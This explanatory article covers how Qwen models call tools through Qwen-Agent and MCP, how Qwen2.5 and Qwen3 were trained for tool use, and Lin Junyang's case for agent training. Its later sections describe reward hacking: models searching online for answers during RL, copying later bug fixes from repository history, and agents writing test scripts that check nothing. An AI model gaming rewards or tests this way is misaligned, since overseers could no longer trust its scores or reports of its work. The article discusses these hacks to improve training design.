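# Lin Junyang on Qwen-Agent, function calling and tool use

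## How Qwen models call tools: function calling, Qwen-Agent and MCP

Qwen is a family of large language models from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Alibaba has released many of them with open weights, which means anyone can download the models' parameters and run them, even if the training data and code aren't public. Teams built the models and the software around them, and Lin Junyang, who also goes by Justin Lin, led the work on the models until March 2026. Dina reported in *The man who built Qwen has a new lab* (2026) that Lin took a bachelor's degree in English literature and a master's in linguistics at Peking University, joined Alibaba's DAMO Academy, a research institute, in 2019, and worked on language generation for search on the shopping site Taobao before turning to Qwen.

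Lin came to argue publicly that AI work was moving from training models to training agents. An agent is a model that works towards a goal over several steps by using tools and reacting to the results. A tool is a program outside the model, such as a search engine or a file system, that runs at the model's request. An agent's harness is the software that supplies its tools, memory and execution environment. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, while reinforcement learning rewards it for outputs or actions that score well.

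Underneath all this lies a fairly humble mechanism, function calling: the model names a tool and its arguments in a fixed format, software runs the tool, and the result goes back to the model. (Some people call this "tool use" and treat functions as one kind of tool. The difference is slight.)

### The function-calling loop

Qwen's *Function Calling*, a guide for developers working with the Qwen3 models of 2025, breaks the procedure into four steps. The application gives the model a set of functions, with instructions for each. The model picks one or more of them, or none, though the application can also force a choice. If the model picks any, it specifies each function and its arguments. The application then runs the functions and, if the task needs more work, passes the results back to the model.

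The guide's worked example has two Python functions, one that gets the current temperature in a place and one that gets the temperature there on a given date. The developer describes both in JSON Schema, a standard notation for specifying which fields data must have and their types. Each description gives the function's name, purpose and parameters. The first function requires a location in the form "City, State, Country" and accepts an optional unit, which defaults to Celsius. The second also requires a date.

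The user then asks for the temperature in San Francisco now and tomorrow, and adds that the current date is 2024-09-30. The model has no clock, so without that last part it could not work out which day "tomorrow" is. It must also supply the state and the country, which the user left out, and see that the question calls for two different functions. Qwen3 has a thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before the answer, and a non-thinking mode, in which it does not. In thinking mode the sample output works through the date, the default unit and the form of the location one by one. In non-thinking mode the model goes straight to the calls, and they are the same two calls, both in a single turn. When the guide repeats the exercise through vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, the second call amounts to this:

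```json
{"name": "get_temperature_date",
 "arguments": {"location": "San Francisco, CA, USA", "date": "2024-10-01"}}
```

The model only writes text, so no function has run yet. The application reads the text and handles the two calls in the order the model wrote them. For each call, it finds the Python function with that name, runs it with the given arguments and adds the result to the conversation as a new message. The results are 26.1 and 25.9 °C. The application then runs the model again on the longer conversation, and the model writes an ordinary answer saying that it is 26.1 °C now and will be about 25.9 °C tomorrow.

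Both functions are dummies that return those two numbers for any city and any date. The model still presents 25.9 °C as tomorrow's forecast because the returned text is its only source. The example demonstrates the protocol, but whether an answer is true depends on the tool as much as on the model.

Alibaba has since replaced Qwen3 with newer models, but the division of labour between model and application is the same. Alibaba Cloud's *Function Calling* guide, which covers models up to the Qwen4-Max series, describes a loop in which the model returns an instruction in JSON, the application runs the tool, and a second call to the model produces the reply.

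### What "native" tool calling means

A language model receives one long run of text rather than a list of messages. A chat template is the fixed layout that turns messages, tool descriptions and tool results into that text. Qwen3's template comes in a file with the model and supports what the guide calls Hermes-style tool use, a format associated with the research group Nous Research and its Hermes models.

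A developer writing on CSDN, a Chinese programming site, worked through what the template of the small Qwen3-1.7B model produces for a conversation about adding 10 and 20. The call to the calculator appears in the assistant's turn as a JSON object between two "tool_call" tags. The result, 30, comes back in a user's turn between two "tool_response" tags. The model therefore receives the output of a tool, such as a calculator result or a web page, as text in the same kind of turn as the user's own words, and only the tags distinguish the two.

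The Qwen guide says that function calling is "essentially implemented using prompt engineering", i.e. by careful wording and arrangement of the model's input. Native support consists of a template that ships with the model and training that has made the model familiar with this sort of format. Such training predates Qwen3. An earlier edition of the guide, Qwen's *Function Calling* for the Qwen2 models, mentions pre-training on two templates, one that the team designed itself and one based on a method called ReAct. This training makes a well-formed call likely but not certain. The Qwen team warns that even with a proper template the model may depart from the protocol, and may write a call so malformed that no parser can read it. The team tells developers to have countermeasures ready in production code, and describes fine-tuning on one's own data as the ultimate solution.

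ReAct (from "reasoning" and "acting") shows how much can depend on the prompt's layout. Its prompt instructs the model to write a thought, an action, the input to that action and an observation, repeating the sequence as needed. The observation is meant to be the tool's real output, so the software has to stop the model before it generates its own. When a stopword such as "Observation" appears, the software halts generation, runs the tool and pastes in the result.

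That works as long as the stopword appears only where the template puts it. But a reasoning model first writes a long passage of free text, which may well include the stopword or a full draft of an action that the model then drops. The software has no good way to tell such a draft from a real request, so it might cut off the reasoning or run a tool that the model hasn't requested. The Qwen team therefore advises against stopword templates for models like Qwen3.

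### Qwen-Agent

Qwen-Agent, the Qwen team's open-source Python framework for building agents on Qwen models, saves developers from writing the whole loop by hand. Its first packaged version dates from 7 April 2024, according to the release list in piwheels' *qwen-agent*. Alibaba also runs it in the backend of Qwen Chat, its public chatbot.

The project's README, *Qwen-Agent*, divides the framework into basic components, such as models and tools, and agents that combine them. Model classes connect to a Qwen model, either on Alibaba's cloud or on the developer's own machine, and handle function calling. Each tool class holds a description, a list of parameters and the code to run. One agent class runs the function-calling loop, another, called Assistant, can also read files, and another still supports ReAct. The built-in tools include a code interpreter, which runs Python that the model has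 written. The framework handles long documents through retrieval, splitting a document into pieces and looking up the relevant ones instead of giving the model everything at once.

In the README's main example, the developer adds a custom tool that generates images, switches on the code interpreter, and supplies a PDF that describes image operations. The developer also instructs the agent to generate a picture, download it by running code, and choose the right operation from the PDF. A user can then type "draw a dog and rotate it 90 degrees".

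Qwen's *Function Calling*, a documentation page on the hosting site Mintlify, describes the process and cites the repository's files and line numbers. Qwen-Agent first inserts the function descriptions into the system message, the block of instructions at the start of the conversation. The model replies in plain text, and Qwen-Agent searches that text for a call and moves it into a structured field, where the agent class can find it. The agent runs the tool, appends the result and queries the model again, up to a fixed maximum number of model calls per run. The default format is called "nous", after Nous Research. An older Qwen-specific format is still available, and the Mintlify page describes it as optimized for Qwen models, but the README recommends "nous" for Qwen3 and is the better guide here. Reasoning complicates the search for calls even without stopwords, and developers can set an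 option to tell the parser whether the model's thoughts arrive mixed in with its answer or in a separate field.

Qwen-Agent parses tool calls itself, so it can conflict with the serving software. The Qwen guide tells developers to start vLLM with a Hermes parser enabled, while the README tells them to leave that parser off for Qwen3. The instructions differ because the guide is for developers who query vLLM directly and need it to extract the calls. With Qwen-Agent, vLLM's parser would remove the tags before Qwen-Agent could parse them.

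For Qwen3-Coder, a version specialised in programming, the README reverses the advice: switch on vLLM's parsing, and set an option in Qwen-Agent, `use_raw_api`, that makes it accept calls which the server has already extracted. The README gives no reason, but the likely one is that Qwen3-Coder writes its calls differently. The documentation of EasyDeL, a separate software library with its own parser for the model, shows an XML-style layout with one tag for the function and one for each parameter, in place of a single JSON object. A parser for that layout also has to convert each value to the right type. (Read literally, the README would have developers use the Hermes parser for Qwen3-Coder too. Presumably they should name one that fits the XML layout.)

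### How a tool on an MCP server reaches the model

Everything so far assumes that someone has written a description and some connecting code for each tool. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is an open standard by which tools and data sources describe themselves to AI applications. A program that offers tools in this way is an MCP server. In its tutorial for Qwen-Agent, the Qwen team connects two of them, one that tells the time and one that fetches web pages. The configuration is short:

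```json
{"mcpServers": {
  "fetch": {"command": "uvx", "args": ["mcp-server-fetch"]},
  "time":  {"command": "uvx",
            "args": ["mcp-server-time", "--local-timezone=Asia/Shanghai"]}
}}
```

Each entry names a server and gives the command that starts it. Here the command is `uvx`, which runs a Python package, downloading it first if necessary. The developer adds this block to the agent's list of tools, next to the built-in code interpreter. In the tutorial, the agent then has to report the latest news from the Qwen blog, given only the blog's address. The developer doesn't describe what "fetch" does or which arguments it takes.

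The framework gets this information when the agent starts. According to Qwen's *MCP Integration*, another of the Mintlify pages, the agent class goes through its list of tools and passes any entry with the key `mcpServers` to a component called MCPManager, which launches the server and requests its list of tools. Qwen's *MCP Manager* describes the result as a list of BaseTool objects, the same class to which the built-in tools belong. The agent stores each of them by name in an internal table, `function_map`, with its other tools.

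From then on, the framework treats an MCP tool like any other. Its description goes into the system message, the model writes a call in the usual format, and the agent looks up the name in its table. The only difference is that the tool object passes the arguments to the server and waits for the reply. One developer who logged a full session on CSDN connected a server for SQLite, a small database system, and got six tools from that single entry. The CSDN walk-through of the code shows the names of two of them, `sqlite-create_table` and `sqlite-write_query`.

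In the code, the framework starts the MCP servers, discovers the tools and carries messages back and forth. The model reads the tool descriptions, chooses a tool, fills in the arguments and uses the result, which is function calling. *Qwen3接入MCP,企业级智能体开发实战!Qwen3原生MCP能力解析*, a tutorial on the Chinese developer site Juejin, presents Qwen3 as the world's first large model with native MCP support, but the code does not support that claim. The logged CSDN session also supports this reading, since the developer ran the same set-up with DeepSeek-R1, another company's model, and found that all the models tested did reasonably well. A weaker claim, that Qwen3 is good at choosing among many tools and planning a sequence of calls, may be right, but it concerns training and test scores and has little to do with MCP.

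The dates may have encouraged the confusion. In January 2025, Qwen's README had no MCP installation option. By 1 May 2025 it did, and in that day's news entry Qwen announced MCP examples and a tool-calling demo for Qwen3. The piwheels list has no releases between mid-December 2024 and 18 March 2025, then six through 1 May. MCP support therefore almost certainly arrived in one of those six, within weeks of Qwen3.

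### What stands between a request and its execution

Since the model only writes requests, the harness is the natural place to check them. Qwen-Agent does very little checking. In the loop on the Mintlify page, one method tests whether the model's message contains a call, and if it does, the next line runs the tool. The loop has no step that asks a user to approve the call, and the MCP page describes no such step for external tools.

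That page does advise developers to use only servers they trust, read the source code first, confine file access to chosen directories, make it read-only where possible, and give database connections minimal permissions. These precautions are sensible, and a read-only file server does prevent some accidents. But the developer has to take them all in advance, and none involves checking individual calls. The page's database assistant comes with suggested requests such as creating a table of students and adding a six-year-old named Han Meimei. Each of these changes the database, and the code as shown makes the change as soon as the model generates the call.

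Sources disagree on whether the code interpreter is sandboxed. A copy of the README with news up to September 2025 carries a disclaimer that the interpreter is "not sandboxed", runs code in the user's own environment, and should not be used directly in production. Qwen's *Code Interpreter*, on Mintlify, describes code running in a Docker container, a sealed-off environment with its own file system and access to only one working folder on the host machine. A time limit, 30 seconds by default, stops runaway programs. The team most likely added the container after that copy of the README, so it is safer to assume that the disclaimer applies to older versions.

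Even the container provides incomplete protection. Code inside it can still alter or delete anything in the shared folder. The developer can set limits on memory and processor use, so presumably they are not on by default. The page also claims that the container is isolated from the host's network, but that does not rule out internet access.

The container isolates only the code interpreter. According to the CSDN walk-through, Qwen-Agent starts a local MCP server as a child process of the application. The server therefore usually runs on the host with the permissions of whoever launched the agent. Commands like `uvx` also fetch and run third-party code before the model generates anything. If an agent runs its Python in a container and uses a file-system server for its documents, only the Python is isolated.

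Changkun Ou, who surveyed approval mechanisms in February 2026, found none in MCP itself. The protocol has no standard message for requesting approval and no field for marking a tool as needing it, so each application has to build its own mechanism, and the results vary widely. Alibaba has built one for Qwen Code, a separate coding agent. Qwen's *Approval Modes* explains that users can approve a tool once or always, trust particular MCP servers, and write rules that, for example, allow a test command but refuse any command that begins with `rm`, which deletes files.

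Qwen-Agent is a library and Qwen Code is a finished product, which partly explains the difference. A program built with Qwen-Agent may run with no user present to approve a tool call. Every tool call in the agent class passes through a single method, `_call_tool`, and the Mintlify documentation shows how to override it to catch errors. A developer who wants a check could add a confirmation request there with a few lines of code.

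## How Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 were trained to use tools, and what Alibaba measured

In any harness, an agent needs a model that can pick a suitable tool and write a call that the software can parse. Models learn much of this skill in post-training, the stages that turn a model that only continues text into an assistant. Alibaba has published a fair amount about how it post-trained Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, but little of it concerns tools.

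### Qwen2.5

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes supervised fine-tuning followed by two stages of reinforcement learning (RL). It gives the size of the fine-tuning set as "millions" of examples in one passage and "over 1 million" elsewhere.

The first RL stage was offline, meaning the team prepared the training signal in advance. The fine-tuned model answered new questions in mathematics, coding, instruction following and logic. The team sorted the answers into passes and failures and built about 150,000 training pairs. It then used direct preference optimization to train the model to favour the passing answer in each pair.

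In the second, online stage, the model wrote fresh answers during training and a separate reward model scored them for qualities such as truthfulness, helpfulness and conciseness. The algorithm was group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which recurs in the later Qwen work. For each question it samples a group of answers (eight, for Qwen2.5) and compares each one with the rest. In the standard form, an answer with reward rᵢ gets the advantage

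Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all eight answers score the same, the model learns nothing from the question, which is presumably why the team prioritized questions whose answers varied most in score.

Little of this concerns tools. The team lists eight areas in which it improved the fine-tuning data, including long texts and logical reasoning but not tool use. It doesn't mention tools in its account of either RL stage. It does promise "easier tool use" than in Qwen2, and it added two control tokens (reserved units of text) for tool functions, but it reports no tool-use benchmark.

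Qwen2.5 was probably trained to use tools. Alibaba mentioned training on tool-call templates in Qwen2's documentation, and Qwen2.5-72B later did respectably on a public test of tool calls. But outsiders can't work out from the report how much tool data there was or what it looked like.

### Qwen3's four stages

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists Lin among 60 core contributors, in alphabetical order. It places tool-use training in the last of four post-training stages.

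The first stage fine-tuned the model on long worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code, logic and science. The second applied GRPO to 3,995 problems, each paired with a way to check the answer. The third added the non-thinking mode by fine-tuning on answers with and without written reasoning. The team lists coding, mathematics, translation, role-play and several other tasks among the non-thinking examples, but again not tool use.

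The fourth stage, General RL, covered more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria. Some tasks trained the model to follow instructions or keep to a format. Others trained it to please users in open-ended conversation or to answer from retrieved documents. Another group was labeled "Agent Ability".

The team used three kinds of reward across these tasks. Rules scored what software can check, such as whether a response followed a required format. Where the team had a reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B compared the model's response with it, so that a correct answer wouldn't be marked wrong for unusual wording. For everything else, a reward model trained on human preferences scored the response without a reference answer.

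The account of Agent Ability is two sentences long. The model learned to call tools through designated interfaces, and during training it could complete whole multi-turn interactions with "real environment execution feedback". This means the model has to continue from whatever its call returned, including errors, so it can learn to recover from its own mistakes. Fine-tuning on recorded transcripts doesn't give it that practice, because the next tool result is always the recorded one, however bad the model's own call would have been.

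The team doesn't name the tools or environments, or say how many agent tasks there were, how long the interactions were, or which of the three rewards applied to the agent tasks. The type of reward matters because a rule can check whether a program ran or a record changed, whereas a model that judges only the transcript might accept a convincing account of work that never happened. This would be reward hacking, i.e. scoring well in training by a shortcut that doesn't do the intended task. The team recommends well-designed rules against it, but doesn't say whether such rules scored the agent tasks.

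Only Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-32B went through all four stages. The six smaller models learned from these two by distillation. They first imitated answers that larger models had written in both modes. They then wrote their own answers and were trained to bring their next-token probabilities closer to those of a larger model. In a trial on Qwen3-8B with mathematics and coding questions, this second step scored 74.4 on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, compared with 67.6 for RL, and used 1,800 GPU hours instead of 17,920. As far as the report shows, Qwen3-8B also learned tool use by distillation, but the team published no such comparison for tools.

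### What the last stage changed

The team also tested Qwen3-32B after each of the last three stages. These are its scores in thinking mode:

| Test | After stage 2 (reasoning RL) | After stage 3 (merging the modes) | After stage 4 (General RL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolUse | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| BFCL v3 | 69.0 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| AIME'24 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |

ToolUse is the team's own unpublished test. Its score includes whether the model recognised the user's intent, formatted the call correctly and filled in the right parameters, in tasks of one or several steps. BFCL v3 is the third version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test of whether models make correct tool calls. IFEval measures how well a model follows explicit instructions. The AIME'24 score is the average accuracy on 30 competition problems, with 64 attempts at each.

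ToolUse therefore rose by 22.2 points and BFCL by 1.3, although both are supposed to measure tool use. The report doesn't explain the difference, but the most likely reason is that the two tests reward different things. A model can gain a lot on format and parameters just by writing tidier calls. BFCL is probably stricter. *AgenticQwen* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes exact-match scoring for the multi-turn part of the next version, BFCL-V4, and if v3 is scored similarly, a tidy call to the wrong function gets no credit there.

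Other results in the same test also suggest that ToolUse depends mostly on form and BFCL more on working out what to do. The ToolUse score rose alongside IFEval, and it gained 7.1 points in stage 3, when the listed training data included no tool tasks. With thinking switched off, the finished model scores 86.5 on ToolUse, slightly higher than with thinking on, but 63.0 on BFCL, which is 7.3 points lower.

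The ToolUse gain may also partly reflect a close resemblance between the test and the training tasks, since the same team designed both. Nothing in the report suggests that test questions leaked into training, but outsiders can't check. BFCL is a safer guide to how much the model improved at unfamiliar tool tasks. General RL raised that score by only 1.3 points, which may be noise, since the report gives no error bars. The model had most of its BFCL ability before the stage that explicitly taught tool use.

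The same training lowered the model's score on AIME'24, a mathematics test, by 2.4 points, 1.9 of them when the team merged the two modes. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, fell from 68.4 to 65.7. The team conjectured that training on a broader range of tasks had weakened the model on the hardest problems, and accepted this for the sake of versatility. Lin later revisited whether merging the modes had been wise. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3’s Agentic Advance* reports that by July 2025 the team had already removed the switch between modes from its updated Qwen3-235B and released separate reasoning and non-reasoning models.

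### Qwen3 against its predecessors and rivals

The Qwen3 report also has BFCL v3 scores for older Qwen models and for other companies' models as of May 2025:

| Model | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 72.5 | – |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.0 | 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63.4 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.0 | 70.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.8 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 | 68.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.8 | – |
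| o1 (OpenAI) | – | 67.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | – | 62.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 56.9 |

With thinking off, Qwen3-32B scored level with Qwen2.5-32B, whose published training recipe doesn't mention tools. The smaller models improved, with Qwen3-8B scoring 4.4 points higher than Qwen2.5-7B. Thinking made a bigger difference, taking Qwen3-8B past Qwen2.5-72B. GPT-4o, without separate reasoning, still outscored every Qwen3 model with thinking on.

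The team didn't test every model in the same way, so the comparison with rivals needs some care. BFCL can present tools through a model's native function-calling format or describe them in an ordinary prompt. All the Qwen3 models used the native format. For some rivals, the team copied scores from the public leaderboard and took the higher of the two formats, which if anything favours the rival. The team tested models missing from the leaderboard only with the prompt format, which could lower the score of a model trained on native calls. The report doesn't identify which rivals were tested which way. Qwen3-235B's eight-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro might therefore be partly due to the format, and its three-point lead over o1 is too small to show much about which model is better.

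### Agent training after Qwen3

In July 2025 the team released Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion parameters. It had trained the model on real programming tasks that took many rounds of tool use, an approach it called long-horizon RL or Agent RL. The main difficulty, according to a passage of the launch post quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, was "environment scaling", and the team built a system that could run 20,000 independent environments at once. Training a coding agent takes many environments because each attempt needs its own copy of a project, where the agent has to edit files and wait for tests to run, whereas software can check the answer to a maths problem instantly. Methods like GRPO multiply this work, since they need several attempts at every task.

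The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), on a later and smaller coding model, describes the tasks in far more detail. Some tasks came from real bug fixes on GitHub. For each fix, an agent built a runnable environment and a script that had to tell the buggy version from the fixed one. The agents sometimes wrote scripts that didn't really test anything, so the team added automatic checks to catch them. For other tasks, the team planted bugs in working code and kept a bug only if existing tests failed with it and passed once it was removed. This yielded about 800,000 tasks.

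In the same report, the team trained models on recorded sessions from several agent frameworks, such as OpenHands and SWE-agent. More training on one framework improved results within it, but the gains didn't carry over well to others. Training on OpenHands helped little in SWE-agent, while the reverse worked moderately well. A model's score as an agent thus depends partly on the software around it, and developers whose framework differs from the ones used in training may get worse results than the benchmark suggests.

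RL on tasks like these can produce sizeable gains. In *SWE-Universe* (2026), Qwen researchers rewarded Qwen3-30B-A3B purely according to whether its code passed a task's tests, and let it take up to 200 turns. They first removed tasks that were too easy or too hard, which under GRPO's formula would produce equal rewards and so no signal. The model's score on SWE-Bench Multilingual, a test of repairing real software in several programming languages, rose from about 32% to a peak of 42.0%. (The peak of a training curve flatters the method slightly, because the best point on a test usually includes some luck.)

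Qwen3.5 was released in February 2026. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* announcement attributes the model's post-training gains over Qwen3 mainly to "extensive scaling of virtually all RL tasks and environments we could conceive". The team says it favoured difficult and varied environments over particular benchmarks. It also describes a training system that runs three to five times faster through several changes, including separate hardware for generating attempts and for updating the model. The announcement doesn't list the environments, and it leaves further results to a later technical report.

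Qwen3.5 scored 72.9 on BFCL-V4, against 67.7 for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. On MCP-Mark, which tests work through MCP servers, it scored 46.1 against 33.5. The gains are substantial, but the team had also changed the architecture and enlarged the pre-training data, so the effect of RL can't be isolated from this comparison. To illustrate that effect, the team averaged each model's rank over five agent benchmarks, but ranks don't show how large a gain is.

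### AgenticQwen's two data loops

Lyu and colleagues, a separate group at Alibaba, studied how far this kind of training could improve small models that are cheap to run. They started from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time. They worried that synthetic training tasks are too alike for a model to keep learning from them for long, so they built two loops, which they call flywheels, to produce harder tasks after each round of RL.

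The reasoning loop collects problems that the model got wrong. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, writes harder variants of the math problems, for example by adding constraints or turning a geometry problem into a physics measurement. It then solves each new problem three times, and the problem stays in the training set only if all three answers agree.

The agentic loop starts with simple procedures, such as finding a flight, booking it and confirming. Qwen3-235B adds branches, such as what to do if the flight is sold out, and then turns each branch into a new task by working backwards to a situation where that branch is the right one to follow. The simulated user may also try to push the agent into the wrong branch.

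In one generated task, a school coach asks the agent to nominate a player for an All-State team and update the player's profile. The rules require a grade average of at least 3.0 and no disciplinary hold. The coach says the academic office has confirmed the player's eligibility, but the records show an average of 2.8 and a hold. To pass, the agent must update the profile and never call the nomination tool, however much the coach insists.

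The school database doesn't exist, so Qwen3-235B invents the tools' replies from a written description of the situation. It also plays the coach and grades the agent by the share of subgoals the agent completes. This takes far fewer resources than running real software, but the tools are only as realistic as the model makes them. The researchers keep a task only if a strong model can solve it by the intended path.

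They tested the trained models on the four multi-turn categories of BFCL-V4 and on TAU-2, a set of customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Over three rounds, with about 100,000 training examples in total, the 8B model's average rose from 23.8 to 47.4. The 30B model's rose from 36.2 to 50.2. Qwen3-235B averaged 52.0. The starting models had already been through Qwen3's ordinary post-training.

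Before this training, Qwen3-8B averaged only 28 on the four multi-turn categories, although it had scored 60.2 on BFCL v3 as a whole. The versions differ, but easy single calls had probably raised the overall score and hidden how badly the small model handled longer exchanges. That would also help explain why this training raised scores so much when General RL had barely changed Qwen3-32B's BFCL score, since the small distilled models had more to learn and were tested where they were weak.

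Nearly two-fifths of the 30B model's total improvement came from one category, in which a function the task needs is missing at first. The model's score there rose from 14.0 to 52.0. In the category where the user leaves out a necessary detail, it rose only from 28.0 to 29.0.

TAU-2 and BFCL have their own scoring, so a lenient simulator can't explain the gains. But the training tasks closely resemble TAU-2's, with their bookings, written policies and persistent customers, so some of the improvement may be specific to that kind of work. On GAIA, a test of general research questions, the 30B model improved less, from 37.3 to 41.7. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that using Qwen models to write, simulate and grade the tasks may introduce a bias towards that family. They stopped after three rounds because both models had come close to Qwen3-235B, the source of their training data, and they expected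 little improvement from a fourth.

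## Lin's argument that agents come after reasoning models

Most of this agent training came after Lin announced the plan. In *The Future of Qwen*, a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, Lin (2025) told developers that the Qwen team dreamed of building a "generalist agent" and was working on Qwen3-Coder. In March 2026, after leaving Alibaba, he expanded the idea into a longer argument about why reasoning models had worked and why agents should come next. There he is more sceptical of long reasoning and more worried about cheating than in the talk.

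### The 2025 talk

In the simplest function-calling loop, a model thinks, requests its tools and then answers from the results. Lin described a more continuous process, in which Qwen3 calls a tool while it is thinking, reads the result and goes on thinking. One of his examples was tidying a computer desktop. With access to the file system, the model chooses a tool, uses it, reads the feedback and continues until it can report that the desktop is in order. It can't plan the whole job in advance because it first has to check which files are there. Lin called his examples very simple and gave no figures for how often the model succeeded.

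Lin treated tool use as an extension of long reasoning. On AIME'24, a mathematics test, Qwen3 scored just over 40 when it could think only briefly and over 80 with a budget of 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). He expected feedback from an environment to increase these gains, presumably because the model would have new information to think about as well as more time.

Lin described his plans for that year and the next as a move "from the era of training models to training agents". They began with pre-training, where he still saw plenty of room for more and cleaner data. He also wanted to use more computing power for RL with environment feedback. Because long interactions produce long records, he promised contexts of at least one million tokens for most Qwen models that year, then ten million, and eventually aimed for unlimited context. Models would also handle more kinds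 of input and output, since an agent that can't see a screen can hardly operate a graphical interface.

He later qualified the part about context. At AGI-Next, a January 2026 summit at Tsinghua University in Beijing, he said that longer context often makes models dumber, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. His general view of where AI was heading was common by then. Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) reports that several Chinese executives at the summit called for a pivot from chatbots to autonomous agents.

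### Reasons for releasing weights

In the 2025 talk, Lin also explained why Alibaba kept releasing weights. Developers' feedback helped the team improve the models, and their interest encouraged it to build more. Models of every size, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, had users. Most of the models came with the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets businesses use and modify them without asking Alibaba's permission.

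Lin gives some more specific reasons in his AGI-Next keynote, translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. In 2023 the team had a 1.8-billion-parameter model for cheap experiments. Lin thought it was almost unusable and saw no point in publishing it. A junior colleague replied that many master's and doctoral students couldn't afford to experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, and that the small one would let a lot of them finally graduate on time. Phone makers then asked for a size in between. Korean developers told Lin they hadn't used Qwen because it understood no Korean, which turned out to be easy to fix.

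That last story is a good example of how a lab benefits from a release. But in the 2025 talk Lin didn't mention any risks, such as a lab being unable to recall weights once people have downloaded them.

### From reasoning to acting

Lin's March 2026 essay, *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*, starts with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which made reasoning something that labs deliberately train for. In his account, RL worked on such models because the rewards were reliable. Software can check the answer to a maths problem and give the same result every time, at almost any scale. A reward based on people's general preferences is weaker because it can favour an answer that merely looks right. Because solutions were long, RL also needed huge numbers of attempts, fast checking and stable updates, so the infrastructure mattered as much as the modelling.

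The Qwen team also wanted to put reasoning and ordinary answering into one model, a combination Lin had presented in 2025 as Qwen3's most important feature. Ideally, the model would judge whether a question needed an instant answer or extended reasoning. Lin now writes that the team "did not get everything right" when it tried to balance merging the two modes against improving its post-training data.

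The data was the hard part, because the two modes require opposite behavior. A good model should be direct, brief and fast when rewriting or labelling text in bulk, but spend more tokens and explore alternatives when solving a difficult problem. Mixing the examples carelessly produces bloated, indecisive thinking and quick answers that are less reliable and more expensive.

Many commercial customers still wanted cheap, predictable answers for batch jobs, and a merged model had no obvious advantage for them. In July 2025 the team split the two modes into separate models so it could work on each mode's data and training independently. The team's measurements fit this account loosely, since merging slightly lowered Qwen3-32B's mathematics score. Lin still thinks a merge can succeed if the model has a smooth range of effort and, ideally, picks the level itself. He points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet,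 GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 all combined the two modes.

Lin then argues that a longer chain of reasoning isn't in itself a sign of intelligence. A model that reasons at the same great length about everything may be failing to prioritise or to act. He credits Anthropic with a more disciplined view, in which the work determines what the thinking is for. In programming, for example, thinking should help a model navigate the code, plan, recover from errors and choose tools.

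This is compatible with the 2025 talk, even though more thinking meant a much better AIME score there. Thinking longer helps with a competition problem because the problem contains everything needed to solve it, but a model can't work out the temperature in San Francisco that way.

Lin calls the alternative agentic thinking, which he defines as "thinking in order to act", with plans that change as feedback comes in. Reasoning benchmarks mostly measure whether the final answer is right, while the test of agentic thinking is whether the model can keep making progress in an environment. The model has to decide when to stop thinking and act, choose which tool to use first, cope with partial or noisy results, change its plan after a failure, and stay coherent over many calls. Because it has to choose between thinking and acting repeatedly within a single task, a mode switch that a developer sets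 beforehand is a crude way to make that choice.

### What training agents requires

Reasoning RL is fairly self-contained, since the model writes a solution and a checker scores it. An agent also uses browsers, terminals, search engines and other software, any of which can be slow. Suppose a coding agent spends two minutes writing and three minutes waiting for tests to run. A processor serving only this attempt would be idle 60% of the time, while the machines that update the model waited for finished attempts.

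Lin therefore wants training and inference (running the model to produce attempts) "more cleanly decoupled", so that a delay in one doesn't stall the other. Alibaba had already separated the hardware for the two when it trained Qwen3.5. The price is that some attempts come from a slightly outdated version of the model, and the training method has to tolerate that. (Lin later calls for "tighter train-serve integration", which sounds like the opposite. Presumably he means that the two should run separately but exchange data and updates quickly.)

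The environments matter at least as much. Lin thinks labs should now obsess over them as they once obsessed over the diversity of fine-tuning data. A good environment is stable and realistic, covers many situations, gives rich feedback and is hard to exploit. Models trained in an unrealistic environment learn skills that fail elsewhere, and if the environment is easy to exploit, they learn to do that rather than do the task.

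He also expects "harness engineering" to become more important. One agent would plan and assign the work, specialist agents would contribute expertise, and sub-agents would do narrow jobs without filling the others' contexts with irrelevant detail. Lin predicts that the core intelligence will increasingly come from how such agents are organised. The competitive edge would therefore move from better RL algorithms and reward signals to better environments and harnesses, and to training that connects a model's decisions with their consequences.

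### Reward hacking and what Lin leaves out

Lin calls reward hacking the hardest challenge in training such systems, and says it becomes much more dangerous once a model has useful tools. A model without tools can guess or write something plausible, but it can't find the answer key.

In one of his examples, a model with access to a search engine learns to look up answers during RL. If the question comes from a published competition, the solution is probably online. Only the answer is graded, so a correct answer found online gets full marks. Training then makes the model more likely to look up the answer instead of solving the problem.

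Another is a coding agent that exploits "future information" in a repository. Labs often build programming tasks by rewinding a project to just before somebody fixed a bug. If the copy still contains the later history, the agent can find the fix there and paste it in, and the tests pass because the fix is real. Lin warns that hidden leaks like this can make a model look superhuman while it learns to cheat.

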